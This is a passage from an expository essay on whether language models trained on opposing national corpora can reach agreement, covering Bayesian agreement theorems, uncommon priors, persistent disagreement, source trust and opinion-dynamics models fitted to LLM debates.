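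The bound on the length of the conversation comes from the squared error, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the answer, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. In the example, the average squared error falls from 0.73 for the opening statement of 0.9 to 0.09 for the reply of 0.1. The drop of 0.64 is the square of the gap between the two statements. In general, a calibrated reply that differs from the last number by more than ε lowers the average squared error on those questions by at least ε². If more than a fraction δ of the questions are still in dispute, the average over all questions falls by at least δε² in each round, which gives the same limit of 1/(δε²) rounds as Aaronson's proof.

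With a long but finite record, Collina and colleagues guarantee agreement within 2/(δε²) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the questions. In the sea-level example, where ε and δ are both 1/4, that is 128 rounds. If the parties exchange only their recommended actions, and count as agreeing when each finds the other's recommendation nearly as good as its own, the number of rounds grows only as 1/(εδ).

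The final predictions are also more accurate than either party's opening ones, and the improvement grows with the length of the conversation. Both parties keep correcting their predictions against outcomes, which is an advantage over Aumann's theorem, where two agents with the same bad prior can agree on something badly wrong.

The researchers give an algorithm that can turn any predictive model into one that meets the condition, whatever its training. It starts with the model's own prediction and adjusts later ones using the record. The algorithm needs on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) questions with known answers. For the sea-level tolerances, that is 262,144 questions, or about seven centuries at one a day. Loosening both tolerances to 1/2 reduces the number to 512. These figures leave out a constant factor and assume the worst possible sequence of questions, so a real pair of models might need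 far fewer.

A track record requires questions with known answers, and many political disputes never produce one. For example, no one is going to announce a definitive answer to which army crossed a border first. Even if an answer did emerge, a model that declines to give numerical estimates on the topic wouldn't build a record on it.

The model with the better record on questions that have checkable answers, such as elections and harvests, can still be wrong about the border, because calibration is an average. Suppose the southern-trained model assigns a probability of 0.9 to "yes" on each of 100 questions. Ninety are about elections and harvests, and the answer to all of them is "yes". Ten are about the border, and the true answer to all of them is "no". The model is perfectly calibrated over the 100 questions but wrong on all ten about the border.

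Conversation calibration is designed to catch this error. If the northern-trained model assigns a probability of 0.1 on the ten border questions and 0.9 on the rest, the ten form their own group, in which the southern-trained model's record is terrible. But the group reveals the error only if the answers to those ten questions become known. Outcomes are most valuable on the questions that divide the two models, and in a national dispute those questions often remain unresolved.

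Some parts of a dispute over a border crossing can still produce testable predictions. Both models could predict what is in a sealed archive before a ministry opens it, how many bodies an excavation will find, or whether a laboratory will date a disputed order to the week before the crossing or the week after. These questions would test each model's grasp of the facts near the border much better than questions about elections would, but they wouldn't help decide whether the crossing was justified.

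### What agreement costs without a common prior

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, calculates how much communication agents need when their priors differ. The paper is mainly about how humans and AI systems could come to agree about values, but the mathematics applies to any question whose answer depends on an unknown state of the world. In the model, N agents face M tasks, and each task has up to D possible states. With high probability, the agents' estimates must end within ε of each other on every task.

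Nayebi measures the distance between two priors, ν, by adding up the differences in probability over all the states. If two priors give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 that the north crossed first, the differences are 0.8 for "north" and 0.8 for "south", so ν is 1.6. The largest possible distance is 2.

In Nayebi's procedure, the agents announce estimates and learn from them, as Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's agents do, until a single prior could account for everybody's current probabilities. Then they all adopt that prior and finish with Aaronson's method. If δ is the overall chance of failure, the number of messages is at most on the order of

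$$MN^2D + \frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}.$$

The first term is the communication needed to reach a common prior, and the second is the communication needed to agree once there is one. Suppose two models discuss one question that depends on twenty yes-or-no facts, so that D is a little over a million. With ε and δ at 1/4, the first term is about four million and the second about 33,000, so nearly all the communication goes into reaching a common prior.

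This guarantee seems to have a gap when applied to opposed models. The proof relies on the claim that while the agents disagree, one of them will soon hear something that rules out a state. That is plausible if the disagreement comes from private information. But if both models have read the same documents and know each other's priors, each model's announced number will be the same in every state, so the announcements will rule out nothing. The procedure will also never reach its second stage, because no single prior can produce both 0.9 and 0.1 from the same information. The procedure lets agents with unlike priors pool what they know, but it gives them no reason to abandon a prior once they have the same information.

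The lower bounds don't depend on this step. They give the number of bits agents must exchange in the worst case, up to a constant factor.

| Which methods of communication the bound covers | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| All of them | MN² log(1/ε) |
| Those that leave the agents' full beliefs closer together than their priors were | MN² (ν + log(1/ε)) |
| Those that first construct a common prior, and in which no single bit is strong evidence | MN² (Dν + log(1/ε)) |

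Agents cannot beat the first bound, however intelligent they are or however much computing power they have. It doubles if the agents have to settle twice as many questions, and quadruples if there are twice as many agents. It doesn't depend on the distance between priors. In the second bound, that distance adds a modest amount. In the third, it is multiplied by the number of states, and the product can outweigh everything else. If ε is 1/4, ν is 1 and D is 1,000, with logarithms to base 2, the factors multiplying MN² in the three bounds are 2, 3 and 1,002.

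How hard it is to overcome unlike priors depends heavily on how the agents try to remove the difference. Two agents who only need similar estimates on one question may manage it easily. Building a shared prior over every possible state of the world is hard, even for perfect reasoners. These are worst-case results, though, and a real border dispute might be much easier than the cases in the proofs.

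Agents with limited computing power have a further problem. They have to learn about each other's priors by sampling, so a small disagreement can be hard to settle because it is hard to find. Nayebi shows that if two priors differ by ν, the agents may need on the order of 1/ν samples before they can usefully send the first message. If the priors differ only over a one-in-a-million possibility, that is about a million samples.

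### Reflection on where priors come from

Hanson's argument in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006) does not depend on new evidence or outcomes, which makes it attractive for debating a border crossing that happened long ago. Hanson points out that standard models of belief take each agent's prior as given, so they cannot represent what the agent thinks about how it came to have that prior. Hanson adds a *pre-prior*, which assigns probabilities both to ordinary events and to the ways the agents might have received their priors.

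An agent is *pre-rational* if its prior agrees with its pre-prior once it takes into account which priors everyone received. If pᵢ is agent i's prior, qᵢ its pre-prior and A any event, then

$$p_i(A) = q_i(A \mid \text{the agents received the priors } p_1, \dots, p_N).$$

On this view, an agent should treat how it was made as one more piece of information. In the blog post *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson asks the reader to imagine learning that someone used a probe to randomly alter their brain a few minutes ago. Most people would no longer want to rely on whatever the probe had changed.

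Suppose a developer tosses a coin to decide which corpus to train a model on. The model will assign a probability of 0.9 to the north having crossed the border first if it gets the southern corpus, and 0.1 if it gets the northern one. The pre-prior probability is 0.5. The coin toss has nothing to do with the border, so its result is no evidence about who crossed first, and a pre-rational model should assign 0.5 whichever corpus it gets. If the corpus also contains real evidence, the model should give that evidence the same weight as it would have if the coin had landed the other way.

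To keep its 0.9, the southern-trained model would have to believe that it was nine times as likely to receive this prior if the north had crossed first as if it had not. It would also have to believe that, apart from this, the northern-trained model's prior has no connection with what happened at the border. The northern-trained model would have to believe the same with the sides reversed. The two would then disagree about where their priors came from, which is the origin dispute in Hanson's title. Hanson concludes that if they agree enough about the origins, they must have the same prior.

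Real developers choose text because of the languages their customers speak, the licenses they can afford or the laws of the country they work in. These reasons have little more to do with who crossed the border than a coin toss does. A model that knows its prior came from the corpus it happened to get is therefore in roughly the same position as the person with the probe. Unlike the argument that traces every difference back to a shared starting point, this one works even if the two models never had a prior in common.

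To favor its own prior, Hanson writes, an agent needs some basis for thinking that the process behind it was substantially better at tracking truth than the process behind other people's. Such a basis may well exist, so the two models need not meet in the middle. If northern censors deleted every report that blamed the north, and southern editors could print what they liked, the southern-trained model has reasonable grounds to stay near 0.9. The debate then shifts from the border to the reliability of the newspapers, on which there is usually more evidence. Researchers can look for leaked censorship orders and published corrections, or compare how each press covered events whose facts later became clear. These checks again rely on track records, but those of the sources instead of the models.

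Not everyone accepts that reason requires pre-rationality. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* treats Hanson's paper as interesting but "not clearly right", though it grants that the paper, if right, would strongly support the common prior. One doubt concerns how you should regard the person you might have been. If you had been born in the Dark Ages, you would have held many beliefs that you now reject. You probably regard that other self as mistaken, rather than as a reasonable person who had received different data. This attitude isn't pre-rational by Hanson's definition, but it doesn't seem foolish.

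The southern-trained model could view the northern-trained one as a modern reader views the Dark Ages. The comparison isn't very good, however, because the modern reader can point to what has improved since then. A model whose corpus was chosen by a coin toss, and which has no evidence in that corpus's favor, can't point to any such improvement.

A more serious difficulty is that pre-rationality only requires the prior and the pre-prior to be consistent. A model that finds a mismatch can lower its prior from 0.9 to 0.5, or it can keep the 0.9 and revise its pre-prior to treat the southern press as an excellent guide to the truth. Hanson's condition allows either repair. We would need a further principle to show that the model should trust its pre-prior more than its prior.

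For a language model this is a practical problem, because the pre-prior comes from the corpus too. A model trained on the southern press gets its account of the border from that press, along with the belief that southern journalists are honest and northern ones take orders. When the model reflects on its origins, it will probably rely on the same articles. Two models could each fully satisfy Hanson's condition, one at 0.9 and the other at 0.1, because they disagree about which newspapers to trust as much as about the border.

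## The view that rational disagreement can last for ever

Hanson's argument left the two models at 0.9 and 0.1, each trusting its own country's newspapers. Several economists have shown that giving them more evidence may not help, even if both see all of it. If two agents are unsure how a source's reports relate to the truth, and start with different guesses about that relationship, they can read the same reports for ever, follow Bayes' rule at every step and still disagree.

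### One news agency, two readings

Suppose a news agency publishes an endless series of reports on which army crossed the border first, each from a different witness. In the long run, 80 percent of the reports name the north. This fits two explanations equally well. Either the north crossed first and the agency is right 80 percent of the time, or the south crossed first and the agency is wrong 80 percent of the time, perhaps because it picks witnesses to please a government.

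Two models read every report. Both start with a probability of 0.5 that the north crossed first, and they differ only about the agency. The trusting model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the agency being right 80 percent of the time, while the suspicious model assigns 0.05. Each assigns the remaining probability to the agency being wrong 80 percent of the time.

| | North crossed first, agency usually right | South crossed first, agency usually wrong | Posterior for the north |
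|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting model | 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 | 0.95 |
| Suspicious model | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 | 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 | 0.05 |

The other two combinations predict that only 20 percent of the reports will name the north, so the evidence rules them out. Most of the change comes early. One report naming the north moves the models' probabilities to 0.77 and 0.23. After ten reports, eight of which name the north, the probabilities round to 0.95 and 0.05, and another million reports in the same proportion would not change those rounded figures. Both models now predict that about 80 percent of future reports will name the north, so their opinions have merged in Blackwell and Dubins's sense, but only about the reports.

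Exchanging posteriors doesn't help either. The suspicious model can calculate the figure of 0.95 in advance from the other's prior and the reports they have both read. The other model would announce 0.95 whichever army had crossed first, so the announcement doesn't rule anything out, and neither does the reply of 0.05. The two posteriors are common knowledge and remain 0.9 apart. This doesn't contradict Aumann's theorem, because the models have no common prior about the agency.

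If the suspicious model didn't know the other model's prior, the announcement would reveal that the other model trusts the agency. That trust would bear on the border only if the suspicious model took it as evidence, as Hanson thinks it should.

A disagreement about the border can also last when the models agree about the agency. Suppose both give a probability of 0.95 that the agency is usually right, but the first starts at 0.9 and the second at 0.1 on the north having crossed first. If 80 percent of the agency's reports name the north, then no number of them can multiply either model's odds by more than 19, which are the odds that the agency is usually right. The models end at about 0.99 and 0.68. Three of the archive documents from the earlier example would have moved the second model further than any number of these reports, because each document tripled the odds.

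### The general result

The economists Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz study the general form of this problem in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (2016). Two agents with different priors watch the same infinite series of signals, and each knows the other's prior. Earlier theorems assumed that each agent knows how often each signal would occur in each possible state of the world, but here the agents can be unsure of these frequencies.

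In the border example, let ρ be the long-run share of reports that name the north. Agent i has one probability density for ρ in case the north crossed first, written f with the subscript N, and another in case the south did, with the subscript S. The main assumption, called full support, is that both densities are positive and finite for every value of ρ. In other words, no frequency is impossible in either state. Once the share has settled, the agent's posterior odds are

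$$\frac{P_i(\text{north} \mid \rho)}{P_i(\text{south} \mid \rho)} = \frac{f^{\,i}_N(\rho)}{f^{\,i}_S(\rho)} \times \frac{P_i(\text{north})}{P_i(\text{south})}.$$

This is Bayes' rule with a single piece of evidence. The agent learns one number, ρ, from the infinite series and then has to judge how well that number fits each state. Both densities are positive and finite, so their ratio is too, and the agent never becomes certain. Two agents end up agreeing only if the difference in how they interpret ρ happens to cancel the difference in their priors exactly.

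The consequences are plainest in an earlier version of the work, *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006). It proves that if two agents read the signals in the same way but have different priors about the state, they will disagree for ever with probability 1, and both know this before the first signal arrives. The agents can also end further apart than they began. If their likelihood ratios differ by at least some fixed amount at every frequency, then for some priors any series of signals with a long-run frequency will widen the gap. The news agency example doesn't have full support because it allows only two accuracies, but Acemoglu and colleagues note that their result needs less than full support and give a similar example with frequencies of 0.3 and 0.7.

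Full support requires an agent to take seriously the possibility that reports naming the north are evidence for the south. This degree of doubt may seem excessive, but Acemoglu and colleagues defend it with the example of weapons inspectors. Nuclear residue at one site is strong evidence of a secret weapons program, and residue at three sites looks conclusive. But if the inspectors find residue everywhere in the country, they should start to suspect their instruments. An agent without such doubts would grow more confident with every reading. Likewise, a reader who finds that every document in a large archive, however trivial, blames the north has reason to question how the archive was assembled.

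### How little doubt it takes

As agents' doubt about a source shrinks, each agent becomes almost certain that it will find out the truth. But even a very small doubt can prevent agreement. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, for any model in which the agents know the frequencies, one can add an arbitrarily small amount of doubt that makes both agents almost certain they will remain substantially apart.

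Their proof uses a construction like this one. Two models assign probabilities to the share of reports that will correctly name the side that crossed first, whether that was the north or the south. One model gives a 99 percent probability to a share between 69.5 and 70.5 percent, and the other gives the same probability to a share between 71.5 and 72.5 percent. Each spreads the remaining 1 percent evenly over all possible shares.

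Suppose the share of reports naming the north settles at 70 percent. The model that expected this share if the north crossed first considers it almost 10,000 times as likely in that case as if the south did, so it becomes nearly certain that the north crossed first. The other model expected about 72 percent if the north crossed first and 28 percent if the south did. It considers 70 percent equally unlikely in both cases, so it treats the reports as uninformative and returns to its prior. If the models began with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 that the north crossed first, they now have almost 1 and 1/3. Before any reports arrive, each model expects that it will learn the truth, that the other will learn nothing, and that their probabilities will end up about 5/9 apart on average. Narrowing the ranges, moving them closer together and reducing the 1 percent only makes each model surer of this.

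This expectation can also delay a deal. Suppose the model at 1/3 owns a ticket that pays 1 if the north crossed first, and the model at 2/3 can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Buying now at the owner's valuation of 1/3 gives the buyer an expected gain of 1/3. But the buyer expects the reports to convince it and leave the owner at 1/3. It therefore waits, because it sees a 2/3 chance of later paying 1/3 for a ticket it will then know is worth 1, an expected gain of 4/9.

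The example depends on ranges with sharp edges, which real doubts seldom have. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore also consider smooth distributions of doubt that keep their shape as they narrow. Each agent has a frequency it considers most likely and a density f for how far the actual frequency might be from it. A number m sets the scale, with a larger m meaning less doubt. Suppose one model expects 90 percent of reports to name the north if the north crossed first and 10 percent if the south did. The other expects 60 and 40 percent. If the share turns out to be 90 percent, the second model is off by 30 points if the north crossed first and by 50 points if the south did. It will lean toward the north by an amount that depends on the ratio f(0.5m)/f(0.3m).

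In general, if the models expect the shares p̂₁ and p̂₂ when the north crossed first, and these differ, agreement survives a small amount of doubt exactly when

$$\lim_{m \to \infty} \frac{f\big(m(\hat p_1 + \hat p_2 - 1)\big)}{f\big(m\,|\hat p_1 - \hat p_2|\big)} = 0 .$$

This is a condition on the tails of f, that is, on how quickly the agent's probability for an error falls as the error gets larger. The normal distribution has thin tails, which fall exponentially or faster. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the ratio in the example is about 0.0003, and it quickly approaches zero as the standard deviation shrinks. The second model then becomes almost certain that the north crossed first, as the first model does. Fat tails fall only as a power of the distance. If f falls with the square of the distance, the ratio is (0.3/0.5)², or 0.36, however small the doubt. Starting from 0.5, the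 second model stops at 0.74 while the first approaches 1.

Fat tails often arise when an agent is also unsure how large its errors are likely to be. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that a normal distribution with an unknown variance can produce the fat-tailed t-distribution. A model's uncertainty about whether a foreign press is slightly slanted or wholly under government control seems to be of this kind. Fat tails are therefore a reasonable assumption for national disputes, but the resulting gap may still be small. If the models' expectations had been 75 and 65 percent instead of 90 and 60, the same calculation would leave a gap of about 0.06.

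Acemoglu and colleagues prove that two agents can also stay close to agreement for as long as one likes before they separate, if the doubt is small enough. The first few dozen signals carry only coarse information, which both agents read in much the same way. Small differences in how they read the frequencies matter later. In a version of the construction above, with priors of 1/3 and 2/3 and frequencies known to about three decimal places, the expected gap shrinks at first and starts growing rapidly only after about 30 signals. A debate over a dozen documents might therefore end in an agreement that a longer debate would undo.

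### The same evidence, opposite conclusions

People with opposed beliefs sometimes both grow more confident after seeing the same evidence, and psychologists have often treated this as a mistake. In a well-known 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't, and their views moved further apart. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, asked when correct reasoning could produce such a result.

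In the main illustration, two doctors disagree about which of two diseases a patient has. A test shows high cholesterol, and each becomes surer of their own diagnosis. This can be rational if the meaning of the result depends on the patient's blood sugar. Suppose both doctors accept that the probability of high cholesterol is 0.9 if the patient has disease 1 and low blood sugar, or disease 2 and high blood sugar, and 0.1 otherwise. But Dr. A gives low blood sugar a probability of 0.9, and Dr. B gives it 0.1. The result is then more than four times as likely under disease 1 for Dr. A, and under disease 2 for Dr. B. If they begin with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for disease 1, they end at about 0.87 and 0.13.

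Jern and colleagues worked out which belief structures allow the same evidence to move two people in opposite directions when they agree on how the variables are related and differ only in their starting probabilities. They considered networks with a hypothesis, a piece of evidence and at most one further variable. If every other influence on the evidence works through the hypothesis, both people must move in the same direction. If something else affects the evidence by a separate route, as blood sugar does, they may move in opposite directions. The news agency example has the second structure, with the agency's reliability in place of blood sugar. The same networks also allow people to move toward each other from opposite sides, so anyone who accepts such convergence as rational must accept that divergence sometimes is too.

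For the death penalty experiment, they suggest that participants may have assumed that researchers tend to find what they already believe and that most experts disagree with the participant. Supporters would then dismiss the study unfavorable to the death penalty as biased and take the favorable one seriously, because its author had apparently reached that finding despite believing the opposite. Opponents would do the reverse. This shows only that the participants could have been reasoning correctly. In the simulations described in *Bayesian Belief Polarization* (2009), Jern, Chang and Kemp found polarization to be "relatively common" among the Bayesian models they considered, so it doesn't depend on an unusual choice of numbers.

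In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst accepts that these Bayesian models account for lasting disagreement and for evidence that drives people apart. But people's opinions often also shift in directions they could have predicted, which the models can't explain. By the martingale property, a standard Bayesian's expected future opinion equals its current one. The trusting model in the news agency example can predict that it will end at either 0.95 or 0.05, but its expected final probability is 0.5, where it started. Both models in the example can predict that a gap will open between them, but not which of them will end up on the northern side. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst argues that predictable polarization can still be rational, but only if we give up some standard Bayesian assumptions.

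This provides a test for language models. If a southern-trained model becomes more committed to the southern account in debate after debate, whatever documents its opponent produces, its behavior doesn't match the rational disagreement that Acemoglu or Jern describe, and ordinary bias would be a simpler explanation.

### Where trust in a source comes from

The suspicious model started out distrusting the news agency. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) shows how a small bias can lead to large differences in trust. The paper's agents face a long series of questions and never learn the true answers. On each question, an agent has its own rough judgment and sees a source's report. Over time, it trusts the source more if the reports tend to match its judgments.

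Gentzkow and colleagues define a source's accuracy α as the correlation between its reports and the truth, and its bias β as the correlation between its reports and one side's preferred answers. The agent's own judgments have an accuracy a and a bias b, defined in the same way. The preferred answers are unrelated to the truth, so the correlation between the source's reports and the agent's judgments is aα + bβ. The agent knows a, but is certain that its own judgments are unbiased. It therefore attributes the whole correlation to the source's accuracy and divides by a:

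$$\text{trust} = \alpha + \frac{b\,\beta}{a} .$$

When the accuracy a is small, even a slight bias has a large effect. Suppose two agents both make judgments of accuracy 0.1, one with a bias of 0.08 toward the south and the other with an equal bias toward the north.

| Source | Accuracy | Bias toward the south | Trust of the agent with the southern bias | Trust of the agent with the northern bias |
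|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.7 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Southern partisan | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.84 | −0.44 |
| Northern partisan | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.44 | 0.84 |

Each agent prefers its own side's partisan source to a far more accurate neutral one, and thinks the other side's source points away from the truth. If the agents' own judgments had an accuracy of 0.8, the same bias would raise their trust in their own side's source only from 0.2 to 0.28.

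The agent assesses sources by comparing them with its own judgments, and Gentzkow and colleagues note that it could instead compare them with a news source it trusts completely from the start. For a language model, the obvious candidate for this standard is what it learned in training. A model that rates an unfamiliar archive by how well it matches a northern corpus would be in the same position as the agent with the northern bias.

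Reading more widely can increase disagreement. In one version of the model, agents can read a neutral source and a partisan source on each side, each as informative as its bias allows. An agent that reads all three can combine them into the slanted mixture that best matches its yardstick. If the agents' bias is small, they disagree more after reading all three than if each had read only one, because they would all have chosen the neutral source. With a larger bias, wider reading can reduce disagreement. When all the sources are unbiased, the agents choose the most accurate one and don't disagree. Gentzkow and colleagues suggest that giving more prominence to sources both sides trust may do more good than exposing each side to the other's sources.

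These agents aren't fully rational, since they are wrongly certain that they are neutral. Gentzkow and colleagues show that one modest error followed by correct reasoning can produce extreme disagreement, which is a weaker claim than Acemoglu and colleagues make. But without that certainty, an agent would have no standard it trusted and could never tell an accurate source from its mirror image. The two models reading the news agency are in this position.

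Sethi and Yildiz (2016), in *Communication with Unknown Perspectives*, offer another reason why agents may keep to their own side's sources, and it doesn't require bias or distrust. In their model, a source's opinion combines its evidence with its perspective, which is what it would have believed without the evidence. A listener who knows the perspective can subtract it. If π is the precision of the source's evidence and v is how precisely the listener knows its perspective, the noise in what the listener hears is

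$$\frac{1}{\pi} + \frac{1}{\pi^2 v} .$$

Suppose a foreign newspaper has evidence of precision 4, but the reader hardly knows its perspective (v is 0.1), so its noise is 0.875. A domestic newspaper has evidence half as precise, but the reader knows its perspective well (v is 10), so its noise is only 0.525. The reader sensibly chooses the domestic paper. Reading it makes its perspective more familiar, so the reader is more likely to choose it again. Eventually the reader may ignore all but a few sources, and a population can split into groups that listen only to their own members. Begby, in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, similarly argues that echo chambers can be bad for a group even if none of its members reason badly.

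In Sethi and Yildiz's model, a reader's choice of source depends on how uncertain the reader is about the source's perspective, not on how far that perspective is from the reader's own. They also find that if everyone starts with good enough knowledge of everyone else's perspective, each person ends up listening to whoever is best informed on each question. This suggests that two national models would get more out of a debate if each first learned how the other side's newspapers usually slant a story. A debate also exposes each model to an opponent it might not have consulted.

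### What can end the disagreement

The most direct reply to Acemoglu's argument is to test the source. Suppose the news agency has also reported on ten questions whose answers later became known, and was right about eight of them. That record is 4,096 times as likely if the agency is usually right as if it is usually wrong. The suspicious model's odds that the agency is usually right rise from 1:19 to about 216:1. Both models then give the north a probability above 0.99, an agreement that even an endless series of reports about the border could not produce.

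The test assumes that the agency is as reliable about the border as about the ten questions. That may be false, just as a forecaster's record on elections may not carry over to harvests. A government press has a reason to report harvests accurately if doing so makes its lies about the war more credible. Suppose both models assign only a 50% chance that the agency's record on the ten questions carries over to the border, and otherwise fall back on their original trust in the agency. The suspicious model then ends at 0.52 and the trusting one at about 0.97, so the test closes half the original gap between them.

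Other replies depend on what kind of doubt the agents have. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that agreement returns if both agents are certain that the source is right more often than not, even if they don't know how accurate it is. One could think it is right 55 percent of the time and the other 90 percent, and an endless series of reports would still bring them together. The agents can therefore keep disagreeing if they doubt whether the source points toward the truth or away from it, but not if they doubt only how noisy it is.

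In a third case, which may be closer to how a controlled press works, a dishonest agency names the north in 80 percent of its reports whatever happened. If the trusting and suspicious models again give honesty probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, they move from 0.5 to about 0.95 and 0.51. The suspicious model learns almost nothing, rather than turning toward the south.

Several independent sources can also help, but only if both agents think each source is more likely to be usually right than usually wrong. Suppose ten agencies, whose reliability is unrelated, each name the north in 80 percent of their reports. A model that gives each agency a 0.6 chance of being usually right ends with a probability of about 0.98 for the north, while a model that gives each a 0.4 chance ends at about 0.02. If all ten agencies get their reports from the same ministry, they count as one agency, and the models end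 at 0.6 and 0.4.

### National disputes that fit the model

Acemoglu and colleagues mention that experts with access to the same data disagreed about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Those who believed it did presumably took contrary evidence from inspectors and journalists as a sign of bias. Agreeing on how often new reports would deny that the weapons existed wouldn't have settled whether they did, which was the question that mattered. But a search of the country could eventually provide an answer.

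Many disputes between national narratives lack even that possibility. The model fits best when the question is about a single past event, almost all the evidence comes through people or institutions with a stake in it, and their honesty is also disputed. Examples include which side fired first, whether a captured order is genuine, and whether a government staged an attack on its own border post. In each case, the evidence one side considers decisive is what the other would expect a dishonest opponent to produce.

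The model fits less well when both sides accept a method of checking, such as an excavation or a laboratory test, that can support or discredit a source. Opposed AI systems may then disagree for a long time, but in principle they need not do so for ever. Disputes over whether a war was just or who ought to own a province fall outside the model.

Even where it fits, opposed models will probably stay apart rather than move further apart. A model would take a northern report blaming the south as evidence for the southern account only if it expected northern papers to blame the south more often when the south was innocent than when it was guilty. More plausibly, the papers would blame the south either way, and a suspicious reader would ignore them. How much models distrust the other side's sources depends on their training, and only experiments on which speakers they believe can measure it.

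## The view that language models follow influence more than evidence

According to the fourth view, language models mostly don't treat what they read in a debate as evidence, although the three earlier views assume they do. A model that reads another model's answer moves part of the way toward it. How far it moves depends on who gave the answer, how many others agree and how strongly the model tends to return to its own position. Someone who knew how much each factor counted could predict, without reading the arguments, how a debate between the northern-trained and southern-trained models would end.

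The view rests on two tendencies in language models. *Conformity* is adopting an answer because others gave it, and *inertia* is repeating one's own earlier answer. Researchers who study how opinions spread among people have long expressed such tendencies as update rules, and several groups have now fitted those rules to language models.

### Averaging until everyone agrees

In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed that each member of a group replace its opinion with a weighted average of everyone's opinions, including its own, and then repeat the step with the new opinions. If $w_{ij}$ is the weight that agent i gives to agent j, and each agent's weights add up to 1, then

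$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t).$$

Suppose the southern-trained model starts at 0.9 and gives its opponent a weight of 0.1, while the northern-trained model starts at 0.1 and gives its opponent a weight of 0.3. After one exchange they are at 0.82 and 0.34. Each further exchange closes 40 percent of the remaining gap, and they approach 0.7. The southern-trained model has three times as much influence on the result because it gives its opponent a third as much weight, regardless of which model has better evidence.

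*A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (2012) restates DeGroot's condition for consensus in larger groups, which is that after some number of rounds at least one agent's starting opinion has influenced everyone. Two camps that give each other's opinions no weight fail this condition, but even a small weight between them is usually enough for everyone to eventually agree on one number.

### Staying tied to a first opinion

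Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen altered DeGroot's rule to allow for groups that never reach consensus. In their version, each agent keeps returning to the opinion it began with. If two agents each give a weight of s to the other's current opinion and 1 − s to their own first opinion, the rule is

$$x_1(t+1) = s\,x_2(t) + (1-s)\,x_1(0), \qquad x_2(t+1) = s\,x_1(t) + (1-s)\,x_2(0).$$

With s at one half, the two models' probabilities develop like this:

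| Round | Southern-trained model | Northern-trained model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| In the long run | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The models agree completely after one exchange, then separate again because each keeps combining the other's latest number with its own first one. In the long run, a third of the original gap remains.

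The general result follows from subtracting one equation from the other. Once the numbers have settled, the gap G satisfies G = −sG + (1 − s)G₀, where G₀ is the gap at the start, so

$$\frac{G}{G_0} = \frac{1-s}{1+s}.$$

If s is 0.1, 82 percent of the gap remains, and if s is 0.9, about 5 percent does. In the first example of this debate, five shared documents shrank the gap from 0.8 to less than 0.04. Influence alone could shrink it that much only if each model gave the other more than 90 percent of the weight. The documents also raised both models' probabilities, which is impossible under either rule so far, because an average always lies within the range of the numbers averaged and so neither model could end above 0.9.

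The weights need not be equal. If the southern-trained model gives its opponent no weight and the northern-trained model gives its opponent full weight, both end at 0.9. A developer who trains a model to repeat an official answer has in effect set its s to zero. How much agreement a debate produces then depends entirely on how far the other model moves toward that answer.

### An anchor that nobody stated

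Real debates do leave the starting range. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, describe three copies of a Llama model discussing a patient's symptoms. All three started at about 0.60 for COVID, the correct diagnosis, and the probability climbed to 0.93. To explain such runs, they give each agent a hidden *anchor*, a fixed position that keeps pulling its answer whatever its peers say. The anchor b may differ from the agent's opening answer:

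$$x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) - \alpha \sum_{j}\big(x_i(t)-x_j(t)\big) - \beta_i\big(x_i(t)-b_i\big).$$

The sum covers the agents whose answers agent i reads. The first correction pulls the agent toward them with strength α, and the second pulls it toward its anchor with strength β. Setting β to zero gives DeGroot's rule, and using the agent's first opinion as the anchor gives Friedkin and Johnsen's rule.

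For two models with the same β, the final gap is β/(β + 2α) times the gap between their anchors, regardless of their opening answers. If α and β are equal, models that open at 0.9 and 0.1 but have anchors at 0.95 and 0.65 settle at 0.85 and 0.75. Most of the northern-trained model's movement from 0.1 to 0.75 would be a return to what its training already inclined it to say, although the transcript would seem to show it accepting the southern account.

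### How well the rules predict real debates

Pokharel and Dantu tested the three rules on 90 runs. In each run, three copies of one model picked likely diseases from a list of 42, stated probabilities and revised them for five rounds, with each copy reading one neighbor's answer. Every model went through each of ten cases three times. The researchers fitted the rules to two of these runs and used them to predict the third. The table gives R-squared for the predicted changes from round to round. A value of 1 means a perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always predicting the average change, and a negative value means worse than that.

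| Model | DeGroot | Friedkin-Johnsen | Hidden anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 |

The anchor rule had looked best for all three models on the runs used to fit it, but it has more adjustable parameters, and for gpt-oss it had evidently fitted noise. The estimated anchors pulled about equally hard in all three models but differed in location. Llama's anchors were far outside the range of its opening answers. The other two models' anchors were close to the range of theirs, so for those models the anchor rule is nearly the same as Friedkin and Johnsen's.

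This modestly supports the influence view. The rule works fairly well for one model, but no rule explains much more than a tenth of the variation in the other two models, which also moved less. Pokharel and Dantu add that they inferred the anchors from the models' answers rather than finding them inside the networks.
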